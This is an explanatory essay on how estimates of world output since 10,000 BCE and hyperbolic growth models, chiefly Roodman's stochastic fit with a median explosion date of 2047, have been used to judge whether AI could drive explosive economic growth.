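# Long-run world output history as a basis for forecasting explosive growth from AI

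## What world output history is and why forecasters used it

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Statisticians have measured it directly only in modern times. For earlier periods, economists estimate it from evidence about population and living standards. Some estimates reach back a million years, but the oldest are the most conjectural, and forecasts of explosive growth rest mainly on the last 12,000 years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, put GWP in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. That is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. By 2019 GWP was about $74 trillion, some 46,000 times as much.

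AI forecasters took up this record to assess a forecast made at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, had defined "transformative" AI as AI that makes GWP grow by 20–30% a year, and had put the chance of it at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, her colleague Davidson (2021) asked whether economics gave good grounds for dismissing such high probabilities for so large a change. He defined explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. No economist has observed world growth that fast, but the long record contains earlier tenfold increases in the growth rate, which is why it interested forecasters.

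### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Output growing at a steady 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in 2.6 years and grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of about 3.7% a year.

Growth is exponential when its rate stays fixed, as with money in an account at constant interest, so every doubling takes the same time. Growth is hyperbolic when its rate rises with the size of the economy. The growth rate equals *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is output, *s* is a constant and *B*, the scale effect, sets how strongly the growth rate rises with output. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles when the economy doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long.

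Take two imaginary economies that start at size 1 and both need 100 years for their first doubling:

| Size | Exponential: year reached | Exponential: growth rate | Hyperbolic (*B* = 1): year reached | Hyperbolic (*B* = 1): growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.7% | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.7% | 150 | 2% |
| 8 | 300 | 0.7% | 175 | 4% |
| 16 | 400 | 0.7% | 187.5 | 8% |
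| 32 | 500 | 0.7% | 193.8 | 16% |
| 64 | 600 | 0.7% | 196.9 | 32% |

The doubling times of the hyperbolic economy (100 years, 50, 25 and so on) add up to 200 however many of them there are. It therefore passes every finite size before year 200, which is its explosion date: the year in which the curve reaches infinity. No real economy can do this, so a hyperbola has to stop describing the world at some point before its explosion date. What a forecaster can hope to learn from it concerns the approach. In the example, growth passes 30% a little over three years before the end. (Some economists call such growth super-exponential, a wider term for any growth whose rate rises over time.)

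### Two trends that conflict

Davidson noted that income per person in the leading economies, which economists call the frontier, has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier. Frontier growth shows no sign of accelerating, and recent figures look a little slower if anything. The average is similar over a longer period, with Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, giving 1.7% a year for the United States since 1820.

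Growth in world output as a whole, by contrast, has accelerated over the long run. In the series that Davidson used, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Output doubles in about 2,300 years at 0.03% growth and in about 230 years at 0.3%. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took some 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continued, the next tenfold increase, from 3% to 30%, would come within decades.

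Part of the difference comes from what each series measures. GWP growth combines growth in frontier income per person, catch-up by poorer countries and population growth. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so early GWP growth was mostly population growth. But population can't account for all of GWP's acceleration, because growth in income per person also sped up in the United States, England and France over the last three centuries. The main disagreement is over which stretch of history to extend. If frontier income per person keeps growing at 2% a year, catch-up and population growth will make GWP grow slightly faster, with no dramatic change before 2100.

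Davidson leaned towards the steady trend for the near future, since its data are more recent and better, and gave the accelerating trend increasing weight over longer horizons. From the raw data alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. Growth rates have risen a great deal before, and he thought 120 years of steady growth was too little evidence that they can't do so again.

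### The outside view

An outside view is a forecast based on past cases rather than the details of the present one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that forecasters do better when they check their detailed reasoning about a case (the inside view) against the record of past cases.

Suppose a family wants to know whether a builder will finish its new kitchen by Christmas. The builder's schedule has the work ending on 10 December, which is the inside view. Of ten neighbours who ordered similar kitchens in the autumn, four had them by Christmas, so the outside view gives a 40% chance. The family can then adjust this estimate for what it knows about its own kitchen. It lowers the estimate to 30% because the cabinets are coming from abroad, then raises it to 45% because the builder has just taken on a second crew. The 40% comes from a count, but the adjustments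 are the family's judgement unless it also knows how imported cabinets and second crews affected the neighbours' kitchens.

Roodman applied the idea to the world economy. In the inside view, as he described it, growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less in this century, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow and because poorer countries will finish catching up. For the outside view, he used the record of how the growth rate has changed at each level of GWP since 10,000 BCE. He claimed only that the conflict between the two views might be instructive, not that the outside view should override the inside one. The comparison with the kitchens is loose in one important way, because there is only one world economy. Instead of ten neighbours, Roodman had successive periods of a single history, each of which grew out of the one before.

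### The population forecast of 1960

The best-known attempt to extend a hyperbola to its explosion date used population rather than output. It appeared in *Doomsday*, published in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because animals compete for food and space. The number of fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, levels off. *Doomsday* suggested that humans might be an exception. Because people communicate and form coalitions against nature, a larger population might grow faster.

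To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula *N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*, in which *N* is population, *t* is the year and *t*₀ is the explosion date. The best fit had *k* at 0.99 and *t*₀ at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with a typical error of 7% in the population figures. A *k* of 0.99 corresponds to a scale effect of about 1.01, so their curve almost exactly matched the growth of the hyperbolic economy in the table, and each doubling took about half of the time remaining before *t*₀. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to estimate the explosion date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

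The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026 and von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that the choice of day was a joke. Roodman suspects that the authors chose the date somewhat informally and fitted the rest of the formula around it. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls the whole forecast as tongue in cheek, a way of urging people to do something about population growth (2026, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*). The 1960 paper supports this reading. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and its last pages propose a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to a little over two children.

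That Friday has passed. World population is about 8.3 billion and growing by 0.83% a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections. The formula gives roughly 76 billion people for mid-2024. The UN (2024) estimated the actual number at 8.2 billion and projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The forecast's failure was slow to show. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula implied only about 1.7%, and has since fallen by more than half. Yet the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's population totals stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, some 25 years after growth began to slow. A close fit to the level of GWP could likewise hide a change in its growth trend. Cohen says the forecast missed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children, and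 that choice later gave forecasters a reason to mark down the GWP forecast. That does not settle the question for output, though, because economic growth has slowed less than population growth, as Roodman points out.

### The standard forecast

Most economists who forecast growth to 2100 extend the steady trend. The most comprehensive expert survey Davidson could find was *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2016 working paper; journal version 2018). They wanted better growth figures for estimating the damage from climate change. On average, their experts expected world output per person to grow by 2.06% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. Every expert thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Davidson found that normal distributions fitted the answers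 well, and these give a chance of explosive growth far below 1%.

He had three reservations. The experts were not specialists in century-long forecasts, and rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The researchers had shown them growth rates for 1900–2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, but had told them nothing about the longer record or about AI. The researchers also didn't ask about outcomes that the experts considered less than 10% likely, which would include explosive growth.

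The answers are also hard to interpret because the question was about average growth over 90 years. Eighty years at 2% followed by ten years at 30% average 4.8% a year, which is still under the 5% line. So an expert could have given the survey's typical upper bound while privately expecting a small chance of explosive growth late in the century. I doubt many did, and Davidson also thought it unlikely, but the answers don't rule it out.

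In a newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked directly about AI. They questioned economists, AI specialists, practised forecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked about total US output, so the figures are not directly comparable with world output per person. The median answer in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. The researchers also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, which has the same title, the 69 economists gave that scenario a 14% chance and expected growth of about 3.5% a year if it happens, with an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0% for 2050. Some of them objected that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

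This weakens the complaint that economists forecast steady growth only because nobody mentioned AI to them. It leaves open whether they are right about what very capable AI would do to an economy, and Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about that than about how fast AI will progress. The forecast built on the long-run record gives a different answer, and it gets there in seven steps:

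1. Economists estimated GWP back to 10,000 BCE and beyond, relying mostly on population figures for the years before 1800.
2. Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to the estimates and obtained a median explosion date of 2047.
3. Forecasters took the fitted curve as their starting estimate of how likely explosive growth is in this century.
4. They lowered the estimate because output has lately grown more slowly than the curve implies.
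5. They lowered it again for the demographic transition, the change after which rising incomes go with fewer births instead of more, because extra output had stopped producing extra people.
6. They raised it because AI might do the work of people, which would turn labour back into an accumulable input, one whose amount rises when output rises.
7. Davidson weighed these adjustments together with the objections and judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

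## How the hyperbolic growth model works and what it projects

The case for extending the GWP curve rests partly on a feedback loop that could have produced it. More people come up with more ideas, ideas raise output, and in a poor society extra output keeps more people alive. Each turn of the loop starts with a larger population than the last, so growth speeds up.

### The loop between people and ideas

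In 1988, the demographer Ronald Lee combined the two halves of the loop between population and technology in one model. In the first half, which comes from Thomas Malthus, better farming lifts income above subsistence, more children survive, and the larger population divides the gain until income per person is back where it began. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) describes the resulting pattern, in which technology improved and population grew greatly for thousands of years, yet living standards seem to have risen very little. For the second half, in which population affects technology, Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup, who had argued that crowding forces people to adopt better methods.

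Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, kept the Malthusian half of the model but replaced the idea that need drives invention. He argued that if it did, innovation should have slowed as incomes rose, but the two rose together. He instead attributed innovation to population size. If everyone has the same chance of having a useful idea, doubling the population doubles the number of ideas.

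His simplest model has three parts:

1. Output is *Y* = *A* × *p*^*α*, where *A* is technology and *p* is population. The amount of land never changes, so *α* is below 1: each extra worker has less land to work and adds less.
2. Population adjusts at once until income per person equals subsistence. This makes population proportional to *A*^(1/(1 − *α*)). If land accounts for a third of output, the exponent is 3, and a 1% improvement in technology feeds about 3% more people.
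3. Technology grows at the rate *g* × *p*, where *g* is each person's research productivity.

Together these make population grow at the rate *g* × *p* / (1 − *α*). Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so the scale effect *B* is 1. Income per person stays at subsistence, so output grows at the same rate as population.

The third part assumes that an inventor adds the same percentage to technology however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones relaxed this assumption with a parameter, *φ*, that measures how existing knowledge affects the yield of new research. At *φ* = 1 the simple model holds. At *φ* = 0 each inventor adds a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology advances. Kremer showed that growth can be hyperbolic even then. If land's share of output is one third, *B* falls from 1 to 2/3 but stays above zero, because extra output still brings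 extra people, who make up for the lower yield. The loop can therefore continue even as ideas get harder to find, provided that births keep responding to output.

Kremer also considered whether technology might have accelerated by itself, without any effect from population. That would require a *φ* of about 4. Technology has doubled since the Second World War, so its growth rate would have risen eightfold, but no such acceleration occurred.

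Kremer estimated *B* from population figures going back a million years. When he gave more weight to longer periods, leaving out the last two observations, so that the data ended in 1960 instead of 1980, raised the estimate from 1.03 to 1.22. With equal weights, leaving them out lowered it from 1.43 to 0.91. Kremer advised taking the figures "with a grain of salt", because quite different values of *B* fit the data almost equally well. He also did not expect the acceleration to last. In his fuller model, births eventually fall as incomes rise, and he noted that without this change, population in the simple model would go to infinity.

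Kremer's other test compared separate regions instead of tracking growth over time. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. On Kremer's account, larger regions should have advanced faster because they could hold more people. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order by land area. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

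This is useful support for the mechanism, but the five cases differed in much besides size. The simple model also predicted magnitudes poorly. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it implied 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, while his source estimated 0.36.

### Why ideas give increasing returns

Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent another's. Two farmers can't use the same ox at the same time, but they can use the same method of ploughing. Roodman illustrates the point with Thomas Jefferson's remark that someone who lights a taper at his "receives light without darkening me". An invention costs the same to develop whether ten people use it or ten million.

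Non-rival ideas give an economy increasing returns. Doubling the number of workers, farms and workshops while know-how stays the same doubles output. Doubling know-how as well doubles output again, to four times its original level. Roodman gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input that can grow increases by an amount equal to current output. The table extends his example by one generation and adds a version in which technology never improves.

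| Generation | Technology fixed: each other input | Technology fixed: output | Technology grows: each input | Technology grows: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 42 | 1,764 |

With technology fixed, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. When technology grows too, output multiplies by 4, then 9, then 49.

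The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this acceleration because technology and labour grow at rates set outside the model, so a richer society does not innovate any faster. In his technical paper, Roodman removed that restriction and let every input respond to output. Steady growth then almost never occurs, and the inputs either explode or decay. In his example with four inputs, the tendency to explode persists for any *φ* above about −8. His calculation from American data for 1930–2015 gives roughly −2, so research could have become much less productive without removing the tendency. But the example also assumes that population responds to output, a link that the demographic transition broke.

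Increasing returns do not by themselves imply a date at which output becomes infinite. Roodman points out that in Lee's model, growth can accelerate forever while output stays finite at every date. In Kremer's model, output reaches infinity in finite time. The two models explain the acceleration by nearly the same economic mechanism, so the infinity depends on the exact form of the equations.

### From the scale effect to an explosion date

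Suppose output *Y* grows at a percentage rate of *s* × *Y*^*B*, with *B* above zero. The explosion date is easiest to find using the quantity *X* = *Y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as output grows. Its percentage rate of change is −*B* times that of output, or −*B* × *s* × *Y*^*B*. Multiplying this rate by *X* gives the yearly change in *X*, which is −*B* × *s* because the powers of *Y* cancel. *X* therefore falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at a definite date, *T*, when *Y* becomes infinite.

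At any earlier year *t*, therefore, *X* = *s* × *B* × (*T* − *t*). Since the growth rate *s* × *Y*^*B* is the same as *s* / *X*, it follows that:

growth rate = 1 / (*B* × (*T* − *t*))

Only the scale effect and the time left before the explosion matter. The table uses a *B* of 0.55 and a *T* of 2047, which are close to Roodman's preferred estimates.

| Year | Years left | Growth per year | Time to next doubling |
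|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 12,046 | 0.015% | 3,800 years |
| 1 CE | 2,046 | 0.09% | 650 years |
| 1400 | 647 | 0.28% | 205 years |
| 1900 | 147 | 1.2% | 47 years |
| 2019 | 28 | 6.5% | 9 years |
| 2041 | 6 | 30% | 2 years |

Each doubling takes about 32% of the time that remains. Explosive growth begins about six years before the explosion date.

Roodman drew a similar line through the GWP data and extended it forward. It reaches $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. For 2019, the line gives about $79 trillion, close to the actual $74 trillion. The growth rates match much less closely. Output grew by about 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019, while the curve in the table implies 5.6%.

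### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve cannot represent shocks such as the Black Death or the world wars, so Roodman built a version of the model that includes random shocks. His paper is dated June 2020 and uses data through 2019. He posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

Shocks complicate the hyperbolic model because each one changes all later growth. For example, the hyperbolic economy with a *B* of 1 starts at size 1 and reaches size 4 after 150 years. If good luck makes it 10% larger at the start, it reaches 6.3 by year 150, which is 57% more, and the explosion date moves from year 200 to year 182. If a plague makes it 10% smaller at the start, it reaches 2.8, which is 31% less, and the explosion date moves to year 222. Equal and opposite shocks therefore do not cancel out, and the range of possible outcomes stretches upwards over time.

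Kremer's statistical method treated growth between two dates as the curve's prediction plus a single independent error. Roodman objected that this is inconsistent. Apply the equation for a five-year period twice, letting the first shock affect the second period, and the result differs from the equation for a ten-year period. The problem matters for his data because the first two GWP figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. He needed an equation in which shocks arrive at every instant and feed into everything that follows:

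d*Y* = (*sY*^(1+*B*) + *δY*) d*t* + *σ*√(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

The left side is the change in output over a very short time, d*t*. On the right:

- *sY*^(1+*B*) is reinvestment, the output that goes into the sources of later output, above all ideas. This is the hyperbolic growth rate multiplied by *Y*, because the equation describes the change in dollars.
- *δY* is a gain or loss at the same percentage rate whatever the size of the economy. Roodman's preferred estimate is a loss of 0.003% a year, with a standard error almost four times as large, so it could easily be zero.
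- d*W* is a random nudge, as likely to go up as down and independent of all earlier ones. The variance of the nudges adds up in proportion to the time elapsed, so one equation can cover both a decade and five millennia.
- *σ*√(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) sets the size of the nudges. They grow with the economy, in dollars and also as a percentage of output.

Roodman chose the form of the last term partly because it makes the equation solvable. When the equation is rewritten in terms of *X*, which falls to zero at the explosion date, it becomes one that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that economists have since used in finance. The solution is an exact formula for how likely any later level of GWP is, given the present level. Most equations of this kind have no such formula, and this one would not have one either under a different rule for the size of the shocks.

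The restriction is convenient, but it makes *B* control both how fast growth accelerates and how quickly shocks grow with the size of the economy. With the preferred estimates, one standard deviation of a year's shocks is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019. The 2019 figure is far too large, since annual growth in Roodman's own series stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% in every year after 1950. He warned that the restriction might misstate how random economic history has been, and it clearly overstates the randomness of recent decades.

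Roodman fit the equation by maximum likelihood, which finds the values of *s*, *B*, *δ* and *σ* that make the recorded history most probable. For any trial set of values, the formula gives the probability of each GWP figure given the one before it, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole series. A computer adjusts the values until the likelihood stops rising. Because the oldest figures are very uncertain, Roodman gave them about a third of the weight of modern ones.

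He tested the method on artificial histories he had generated with *B* set to 0.552. His estimates of *B* had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a method like Kremer's. As he acknowledged, theory guarantees this kind of advantage when the equation is correct. The test therefore supports the fitting method but can't show whether the real economy follows the equation.

Roodman also ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE thousands of times to produce alternative histories. Actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because he had fitted it to the same figures and the histories vary enormously. In a sample of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion came in 1527. The model also fits the industrial take-off and the decades since 1960 less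 well than the percentiles suggest.

### Four samples and a mild preference

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. The versions differ in whether they include three very early figures, the oldest for a million years ago, and in whether they use annual data or one figure per decade after 1950. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Series starts | Data after 1950 | Observations | Scale effect (*B*) | Median explosion date | Chance of never exploding, from 2019 |
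|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9 years) | 5 × 10^−139 |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7 years) | 7 × 10^−44 |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14 years) | 4 × 10^−154 |
| 10,000 BCE | Ten-yearly | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8 years) | 8 × 10^−70 |

He wrote that he "mildly" preferred the last. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the arrival of language some 40,000–50,000 years ago. Before language, he argued, a new tool may have spread no faster than the descendants of its inventors, so a single equation may not suit both periods. He used ten-yearly data because output might swing around a trend in the short run, with booms followed by slower years. In the model, only the present level of output affects what comes next, so the slower years would look like weak long-run growth and make the estimate of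 *B* too low.

Both reasons are sensible but not decisive. Switching from annual to ten-yearly data brings the projected explosion forward by 19 or 26 years, depending on where the series starts. Leaving out the oldest figures delays it by 13 or 6 years, depending on the data interval. Statistical tests favour the ten-yearly samples, in which the model's errors are distributed roughly as they should be. Roodman conceded, however, that faults may just be harder to detect in a smaller sample. In all four samples, the errors come in runs instead of being independent.

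The choice of sample matters little for a forecast of 2100, because even the latest of the four median dates for growth exceeding 30% is about 2065. For 2050 the sample determines the answer, because two of the median dates fall before that year and two after it.

The standard error of 8 years measures how precisely the data determine the median explosion date, and it gives a 95% range of about 16 years either side of 2047. Explosion dates would vary even if the preferred estimates were exactly right, and Roodman's formula would then put nine in ten of them between about 2039 and 2059. Neither range allows for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

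Roodman offers an approximation that links *B* to *φ*, and the preferred fit gives a *φ* of about 1.2, with a standard error of 0.18. He therefore finds no clear sign that ideas have become harder to find over 12,000 years, whereas the American data since 1930 give a *φ* of −2. Either the last century differs from the rest of history, or one equation for the whole economy can't separate research from everything else that responds to output.

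### What a chance of 10^−69 means

The preferred fit gives a probability of about 10^−69 that the world economy never explodes, even though Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make the explosion possible but not inevitable.

The figure of 10^−69 is so small because the model allows output only to explode or decay towards zero. Output can't level off or settle into growth of 3% a year. Decay takes over only where the constant percentage loss outweighs reinvestment, which in the preferred fit happens below a world output of about $69 million, enough to keep some 170,000 people at subsistence. To get there from $74 trillion, the economy would have to shrink about a millionfold through bad luck alone. The figure is roughly the chance of that, so it has no bearing on whether growth will stay moderate.

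The estimated chance of never exploding is very imprecise, even as an answer to that narrow question. Its standard error is about fifty times the estimate, and the chance ranges from 10^−154 to 10^−44 across the four samples. It depends heavily on *δ*, the percentage loss, which could easily be zero. For an economy starting in 10,000 BCE, the paper puts the chance of never exploding at about 1.6 in 10 billion, while Roodman's essay for general readers gives 1 in 100 million. When Roodman fitted the model to the full million years and started it at the beginning, the chance of never exploding was 98%. He saw two possible explanations. Humanity may have been extremely lucky, and only the descendants of a lucky species would be around to notice. Or the model, which he thought was surely incomplete, may be missing something important.

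If a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the economy has stopped following the equation and will keep growing at a moderate rate, the total chance of no explosion is 10% plus 90% of 10^−69, or effectively 10%. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how much the forecaster trusts the model, and fitting the model can't determine that. For example, the 1960 population formula gave a date with a narrow margin of error, but that margin assumed the formula would continue to hold, which it did not.

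### Roodman's reading of the infinity

Roodman does not expect infinite output. Following the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, he regards an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model neglects is about to become important. For example, his equation neglects delay by treating innovation as a continuous stream that spreads everywhere at once. That may be accurate enough when the economy grows by 1% a year but not when it grows by 1% an hour. Allowing for delay would remove the infinity, but output could still become enormous. He thought AI was the most plausible way for that to happen.

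The model also omits the natural world, which he explored with a simulation. He started with the economy whose four inputs all respond to output, and gave it a large population and primitive technology. Population falls at first, and the economy barely changes for centuries before exploding around 1800. The outcome is very sensitive to the starting point, since the economy explodes if the initial stocks of technology, capital and education are 0.03117 but decays if they are 0.03107.

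He then added natural resources to the model. They start out plentiful and renew themselves by 0.1% a year, but production uses them up. At first their slow growth helps, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier. But as output soars, it consumes resources much faster than they can recover. Because production depends on them, output then falls to zero almost as suddenly as it rose.

Roodman used this result to answer people who reject all models of accelerating growth because the models predict infinite output. It shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without ending that way. He did not offer the collapse as a forecast. He chose the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration instead of estimating them, and the people in the simulation never change their behaviour, even as their resources run out. Real societies might switch to other sources of energy.

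Roodman concluded that realistic models of long-run development are unstable. Models in which every input responds to output tend to diverge, upwards or downwards, and he suggested that the world economy may do the same. On this view, two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries are weak evidence that growth will stay steady.

The model's upward tendency has more support than its downward one, though. The upward tendency comes from fitting the model to 12,000 years of gross world product estimates. Roodman added the downward one by hand, through an equation for natural resources, and under the fitted model a collapse from today's output is almost impossible. But the upward tendency requires inputs to keep growing in response to output, and Roodman's analysis shows that steady growth becomes possible again once enough of them stop responding.

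## Whether the figures before 1800 show steady acceleration

World output history supports a hyperbolic curve only if the growth rate rose roughly in step with output over the thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. If growth instead stayed low until then and then jumped, the curve is a poor guide to future growth. Both histories have slow early growth and fast recent growth, so choosing between them depends on figures for times when nobody measured output and few governments counted people.

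### How Roodman built the series

Roodman estimated world output by multiplying estimates of world population and income per person. For population before 10,000 BCE, he used three figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960, starting with 125,000 people in 1 million BCE. He used the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for 10,000 BCE to 1400, and mostly Maddison's figures from 1500.

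Newer estimates are not always better. The economist Robin Hanson dismissed Deevey's numbers as "forty year old speculations" and preferred others, including a 1984 estimate of half a million people for the period before 500,000 BCE. But when Roodman multiplied that study's population density by its inhabited area, he got 9.65 million. He kept Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them, though his preferred sample leaves them out.

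For income per person, Roodman had Maddison's estimates for 1 CE, 1000 and the years from 1500, and he assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. He filled the gaps by assuming that income per person moved with population. Between 1000 and 1500, for example, population in the series rises by 65% and income per person by 38%, so within that period he assumed that income per person changed by about 0.64% for each 1% change in population.

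Many of the points depend on each other because their incomes are interpolated. Of the 36 output figures in the preferred series, 21 are for years before 1500, and 18 of those 21 use an interpolated income, so those 18 add no separate evidence about living standards. A population error also counts more than once, so if the atlas overstates the population of 1200 by 10%, the series overstates output by about 17%. An error in Maddison's income for the year 1000 would shift every interpolated figure between 1 CE and 1500.

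The interpolation can get the direction of change in income wrong. World population in the series falls from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, so the interpolation lowers income from $551 to $541. But historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the same land. Roodman acknowledged that his method might miss such short-term effects.

The interpolation matters much less before 1 CE, because income per person rises by only 17% in 10,000 years while population rises 42-fold. Output growth in that part of the series therefore comes almost entirely from the population estimates.

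The table compares average growth in the series over longer periods with the growth implied by a smooth curve that has a scale effect of 0.55 and an explosion date of 2047.

| Period | Growth per year in the series | Growth per year on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 0.07% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.24% |
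| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.41% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.64% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.90% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Growth rose over the whole period, but very unevenly. In the first millennium CE it was a third of its rate in the previous millennium. Between 1500 and 1700 it was only about one and a half times its rate in the last millennium BCE, and less than half the rate on the curve. The series has one steep rise after 1700 and another around 5000 BCE. The earlier rise depends on population estimates of 4 million for 10,000 BCE and 5 million for 5000 BCE, which differ by far less than the likely error in either.

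Even Davidson's milestone of around 1400, when growth first passed 0.3% a year, rests on a single interval. Output grew by 0.37% a year between 1400 and 1500, while the world was recovering from the plague. The source of the population figures also changes in that interval, from the atlas to Maddison. Growth fell back to 0.13% a year in the seventeenth century.

### How wrong the figures could be

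Roodman took his error ranges from HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use. The ranges are ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% from 2000. HYDE's compilers don't say how likely the true figure is to fall within them. For 1 CE, ±75% puts world population between 42 million and 294 million.

Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but that range may understate the uncertainty. Roodman noted that the estimates are not independent, because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. Estimates for single regions can differ far more. Those for Australia in 1788 range from 300,000 to 1.5 million.

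The economic historian Timothy Guinnane criticized the atlas in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He judged its figures for years before 1500 to be little more than guesses for most countries, and objected that researchers who rely on them miss the improved estimates published since 1978. McEvedy and Jones themselves acknowledged some guesswork: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

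Guinnane's more serious objection is that using the population figures as evidence about economic growth is partly circular, because McEvedy and Jones often inferred a place's population from their view of its economy. His critique is mainly about individual countries, and some errors will cancel in a world total, but errors that the estimates share because they rest on the same view of how ancient economies developed will not.

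In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reported that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that the data from before modern times are mostly too unreliable to show what pattern growth followed.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended the accelerating curve in the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, agreed with much of this. He pointed out that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for 1 CE would be enough to produce the apparent acceleration between ancient and medieval times. Roodman's figures support his point. With 168 million people in 1 CE, population growth rises from 0.037% a year over the previous 10,000 years to 0.064% a year between 1 CE and 1500. With 252 million, which is within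 the error range, growth instead falls slightly, from 0.041% to 0.037% a year.

### Why the explosion date hardly moves

Errors this large change the forecast very little. Roodman refitted his preferred model twice, once with every output figure lowered in line with its error range and once with every figure raised. The shift changes output in 10,000 BCE by a factor of about 2.7 and recent output by about 1%. Lowering the figures reduced the scale effect from 0.55 to 0.49 and moved the median explosion date from 2047 to 2050. Raising them increased the scale effect to 0.62 and moved the date to 2043.

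Roodman also tried estimating early incomes with a method from the economist Bradford De Long, who in 1998 published the first GWP series to cover a million years. De Long found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, incomes were higher when population grew faster, by about $1,165 for each percentage point, and he applied this relationship to earlier population growth. Roodman doubted that a pattern from a period when people were escaping subsistence would hold in earlier periods, when most people lived near it. De Long's method has average world income rising from $404 to $494 in the first millennium CE, whereas Maddison later estimated a fall from $467 to $453.

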